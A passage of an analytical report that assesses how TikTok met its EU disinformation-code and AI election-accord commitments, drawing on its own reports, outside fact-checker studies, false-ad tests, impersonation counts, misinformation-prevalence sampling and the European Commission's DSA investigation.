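TikTok filed the document about a month before the EU endorsed the Code's conversion and the audits that came with it. Auditors check the commitments a company has signed, so each withdrawal left them with less to examine. TikTok may have been dropping commitments that didn't suit its service, but it did so just as its commitments were about to become enforceable in a new way.

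### Election reviews and risk assessments

TikTok's three public reports from March 2025 onward include chapters with its own reviews of nine national elections. TikTok wrote these reviews for the Code, and they may not be the post-election reviews that the Commission recommends under the DSA. The French and Romanian chapters cover some of the same topics, such as rule violations and covert networks, but leave out response times and the reach of the content that TikTok removed, both of which the Commission asks for in its guidelines. TikTok may have given the Commission a fuller review in confidence.

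TikTok's DSA risk assessments are separate from its Code reports. Article 42 of the DSA requires large platforms to publish the assessments, without confidential material, within three months of receiving the related audit report. The Code reports can't replace them because a risk assessment has to examine how TikTok's own design, including its recommendation system, could contribute to harm. In the Romanian chapter, TikTok described at length what outsiders had done to manipulate the platform but did not examine whether its recommendations had helped them.

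## What outside checks found

TikTok's reports don't show how well its measures worked. Several outside groups have examined parts of that question by reading the reports closely, submitting false ads, searching for suspicious accounts or sampling what people watch. Most of their work tests the wider moderation system that TikTok relied on to keep its accord promises, and little of it concerns AI fakes of politicians.

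### Two reviews of TikTok's reports

The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) is an EU-backed network of fact-checkers and researchers. Its study *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* evaluates the reports that TikTok, Google, Meta and Microsoft filed for January to June 2024. EDMO's researchers scored how complete each report was and tried to confirm the companies' claims from outside sources. They also surveyed 91 experts from 25 countries about whether the companies' measures worked.

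TikTok did fairly well by comparison. EDMO called its media literacy work "a more promising case" because it documented a broader range of national campaigns and fact-checking partnerships. TikTok also published figures on the use of its research tools in each member state. It gave much less evidence of results. It reported how often people canceled a share, for example, but didn't give a full assessment of whether its labels and campaigns changed what people believed or did. TikTok had withdrawn from the Code's measure on the evidence behind its labels before EDMO published this criticism.

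The experts thought the platforms' efforts in general were "very limited". EDMO cautions that this part of its work records perceptions, and the respondents all belonged to its network or worked with it. A bigger limitation is that EDMO left out both Commitment 15 on AI and the election chapters. It assessed eight commitments, on media literacy, user tools, research and fact-checking.

*Angstmache & Feindbilder* (Wegner, 2024), a study from EDMO's German-Austrian hub, came closer to the accord's subject. It compared what TikTok and Meta had promised before the European Parliament elections with posts that fact-checkers from four news organizations found on the two companies' platforms. The fact-checkers collected 101 posts in the weeks just before and after the June vote, and another 121 around the 1 September state elections in Saxony and Thuringia.

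Deepfakes, the kind of content the accord was about, were rare in both periods. The best outside evidence on how TikTok handled them is a clip that appeared to show Ricarda Lang, then co-leader of the Greens, fighting back tears. Wegner found three versions on TikTok, one from 21 August, before the state elections, and two from the day after them. None had an AI label. The fact-checking team reported all three but got no reply, and they were still online on 27 October.

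TikTok could perhaps have defended the mocking videos as satire, but that wouldn't explain the missing labels, since TikTok requires them on realistic AI content. The case also shows a weakness in a method TikTok had described to Senator Warner, which was to search for reposts of AI content it had already removed. That search can't find copies of a video if TikTok never removed the first one.

One version of the video carried a link to TikTok's election information page. Wegner took this as a sign that TikTok had reviewed the video and failed to enforce its labeling rule. It seems at least as likely that software added the link because the uploader used election hashtags.

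Across the two periods, the team reported ten TikTok posts as misinformation or deepfakes and received no reply about any of them. One of the ten, a video about a fake Lidl brochure, had disappeared by early July, more than three weeks after the team reported it. The team also reported four videos in which Green politicians asked for votes, but these are weak evidence against TikTok because it bans paid political ads but allows unpaid political posts. Wegner argues that anything a party posts during a campaign should count as advertising.

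The fact-checkers found 50 posts on Facebook and Instagram with fact-checks attached, and none on TikTok. TikTok may have deleted false posts instead of annotating them, as Wegner suspects, but it didn't delete all of them. After a knife attack in Solingen in August, a 17-second clip circulated in which a police chief said everyone had to decide for themselves whether to go to festivals or football matches. The clip stopped just before he said he couldn't recommend staying at home. Meta attached a fact-check within days, but two copies on TikTok were still up in late October with no correction.

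Wegner says the results are not representative. The fact-checkers' collection shows that TikTok left some clear cases online after trained fact-checkers had pointed them out, but it can't show what share of bad posts TikTok missed, because the fact-checkers went looking for such posts.

### False ads

The campaign group Global Witness submitted 16 ads aimed at Irish users to TikTok, YouTube and X shortly before the European Parliament elections (*Ireland*, 2024). Some falsely claimed that outbreaks of disease had closed polling stations. Others told people to vote by text message or email, or incited violence against immigrant voters. X stopped all the ads and suspended the account, and YouTube rejected 14. TikTok approved all 16, and Global Witness withdrew them before anyone could see them.

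TikTok accepted that every ad broke its rules. In a statement carried in RTÉ's *TikTok approved election disinformation ads targeting Ireland*, it said its systems had correctly flagged all of them as possibly political, but a single moderator had then approved them by mistake. It said it had retrained the moderator and changed how it reviewed such ads.

This may well be true, but it isn't very reassuring, because one person's errors were enough to let through 16 ads in a row days before an election, and nobody else at TikTok caught them. The moderator could have rejected the ads without knowing whether the polling stations were open, because TikTok bans any ad that refers to an election.

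The test covered only ad screening, so it didn't measure whether TikTok can detect AI content or how it treats the ordinary videos that make up most of what people watch. But the accord's signatories did worry about AI being used to produce messages like the test's false voting instructions.

Later tests gave mixed results. Before the UK general election that summer, Global Witness submitted four ads to TikTok and YouTube, and neither platform approved any. In October, Global Witness tested ads in the United States. TikTok told Fortune (2024) that it had wrongly approved four of them at the first stage of moderation, though none had run.

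The group tested TikTok in Ireland again in November, submitting English and Irish versions of 14 ads that used odd characters and symbols to get past automated filters. TikTok approved three in English and eight in Irish, Euronews (2024) reported. TikTok did better on the English ads than it had in June, even though these were designed to be harder to catch. The higher number approved in Irish suggests that TikTok screened less well in a language with few speakers, although 14 ads are too few to measure the gap precisely.

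### Accounts posing as politicians

Between May and July 2024, Democracy Reporting International, a nongovernmental group that monitors elections, flagged 116 TikTok accounts that people could mistake for those of a party or candidate. The accounts were linked to 31 parties and politicians in 15 EU countries and had nearly three million followers in total. About four in five of the accounts supported the far right.

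Democracy Reporting International's *The Big Loophole (and how to close it)* calls these accounts "murky" because the group often couldn't tell who ran them. Some were near-copies of official accounts. One used the same photo, description and videos as the apparent official account of Alice Weidel, a leader of the German AfD party. Others were labelled as fan accounts, which TikTok allows if the label is in the account name. An account for the French politician Jordan Bardella had the label only in its description, and the group had to report it twice before TikTok took it down.

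Party activists probably ran some of them. A researcher working with the group followed a Telegram channel called "TikTok Guerrilla", where the AfD's youth wing told members to create many new accounts and edit videos to avoid automatic moderation.

TikTok removed 51 of the 116 accounts, or 44%. It didn't dispute the findings when the group sent them before publication. It replied that it prohibited impersonation, helped political accounts apply for verified badges, and was already reviewing some of the accounts. TikTok required badges for politicians in the United States, as it had told Warner, but left them optional for the European elections, which was a weaker safeguard against impostors.

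By the time Democracy Reporting International published *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025), it had counted 735 such accounts across five elections in 2024 and 2025. TikTok removed 78.9% of them after the group reported them, a much better response than in mid-2024. TikTok presumably removed those roughly 580 accounts because they broke its rules, so the removals are also close to an admission that it had missed them. The group found them first, although in 2024 it had used only manual spot checks that any user could do.

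These accounts have only a loose connection to the accord, because copying a politician's photo and reposting real speeches requires no AI. The group does not claim that such accounts decided any elections. It warns against overestimating coordinated fake activity, which it describes as limited in quantity.

### How much misinformation people saw

All the evidence so far consists of cases that someone went looking for. Measuring how common false content is requires a sample of what people watch. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, published in March 2026, comes closest to that. The fact-checking organization and its partners studied TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, X and YouTube in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, using data from October 2025.

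They had asked each platform for a random sample of 200,000 posts per language. Only LinkedIn supplied one. TikTok gave them access to a search tool for researchers, so they had to build their own sample:

1. They searched for about 100 keywords per language on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half were neutral terms such as "migrants", and the rest were ambiguous or typical of misinformation.
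2. They used a language model to filter out irrelevant posts.
3. They drew 500 posts per platform in each country, weighted by views, so a video with a million views was 100 times as likely to be picked as one with 10,000.
4. Fact-checkers classified every post. A second fact-checker independently reviewed a fifth of them, and the two agreed 85% of the time.

On TikTok, 25% of the posts that counted toward the measure contained false or misleading claims, with a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. That was the highest share of the six platforms. Facebook came next with 15%, and X had 11%. TikTok's share was about 20% in the first round, in spring 2025.

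The figure covers only contentious topics, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of all TikTok videos are false. The researchers chose half of the keywords partly because misinformation often uses them, and they left irrelevant posts, hate speech and merely suggestive content out of the calculation. The fact-checkers' definition of misinformation was probably broader than TikTok's rules, so some of the videos they marked as false, such as those making dubious claims about natural remedies, may have been allowed on the platform.

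Even so, the study covers the videos TikTok missed, which TikTok's proactive removal rate leaves out. Science Feedback sampled videos that people were watching, so any false video still on the platform could raise the study's figure, and popular ones were the most likely to do so. One measure can easily improve while the other worsens. During 2025, TikTok's proactive rate for AI and edited media in the EU rose slightly, while misinformation's share of the TikTok sample also grew.

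Prevalence is also an incomplete measure, because it can't show how many false videos TikTok stopped. If uploaders had made three times as many false videos, their share could have risen even as moderation improved.

### AI fakes and missing labels

Science Feedback also checked how much of the misinformation used AI-made images or video. TikTok again had the highest share, at 24%, followed by YouTube at 19%. Combined with TikTok's prevalence figure, this implies that about 6% of the TikTok posts in the prevalence measure were both misleading and at least partly AI-made. The fact-checkers identified AI content by eye, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

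Most of the AI-made misinformation the study found on TikTok had little to do with elections. Health claims made up 57% of it, and migration and the war in Ukraine accounted for most of the rest. The accord didn't cover content such as a fake doctor selling a remedy, though it may do harm. The study is therefore better evidence of how well TikTok spots and labels AI content in general than of how well it handles political deepfakes.

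Only 16.5% of the AI-made misinformation across all six platforms had a visible label. Labeled TikTok posts probably made up 14% of all the AI-made misinformation. Science Feedback instead describes 14% as TikTok's own labeling rate, and gives rates of 1.8% for Facebook, 0.9% for YouTube and zero for the others. These can't be each platform's own rate, because the overall rate would then be higher than all of them. They do add up to almost exactly the overall rate, as shares of the total would. Facebook's sample also seems to have contained fewer than 20 AI-made misleading posts, so a labeling rate of 1.8% there would mean less than one labeled post.

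TikTok's labeling rate for misleading AI posts, calculated from the other percentages, was roughly one in four, compared with about one in six for Facebook and well under one in ten for YouTube. Facebook had so few of these posts that the difference between its rate and TikTok's could be due to chance. TikTok's label is easier to see because it appears on the video itself, while Facebook and YouTube put theirs where most people won't look. TikTok's automatic labels quadrupled in the same half-year, but about three-quarters of the misleading AI videos in its sample still had no label, so adding many labels evidently doesn't guarantee that they reach the videos where viewers most need them.

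The study also found that TikTok accounts that repeatedly shared false information got about twice as many interactions per post and follower as credible ones, a much smaller gap than on YouTube (11 times) or X (about 10 times). TikTok's credible accounts were also gaining followers faster. However, repeat sources of false information made up about a third of the most-viewed accounts in the TikTok data, more than on any other platform.

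### The Commission's investigation

Outside groups can see what appears on TikTok, but not how its recommendation system selected it. The European Commission can demand that information. The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok under the DSA on 17 December 2024, 11 days after a Romanian court annulled the country's presidential election.

The Commission is investigating whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced the risk that coordinated or automated accounts would exploit its recommendation system. It is also examining TikTok's policies on political ads and paid political content, including whether the company took account of regional and language-specific risks. That summer, Global Witness had announced a complaint to the EU regulator over the Irish ads, and Democracy Reporting International had urged the Commission to question TikTok about impersonation.

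Opening proceedings does not establish a breach, and the election case was still open in December 2025. That month, the Commission closed a separate case about TikTok's public ad library by making the company's commitments binding. The settlement does not address whether TikTok handled the Romanian election properly, but it should help researchers who use the library. When Wegner's team searched it for the Greens, Olaf Scholz and Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann, each search returned the same 471,857 results, mostly commercial ads.

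The DSA's independent auditors also see more than outside groups do, but their checks on the Code commitments came too late for the 2024 elections. The Commission's case on Romania is more promising because, before opening it, the Commission had ordered TikTok to preserve internal data on its recommendation system and on the risks of manipulation from the day of the first round onward.
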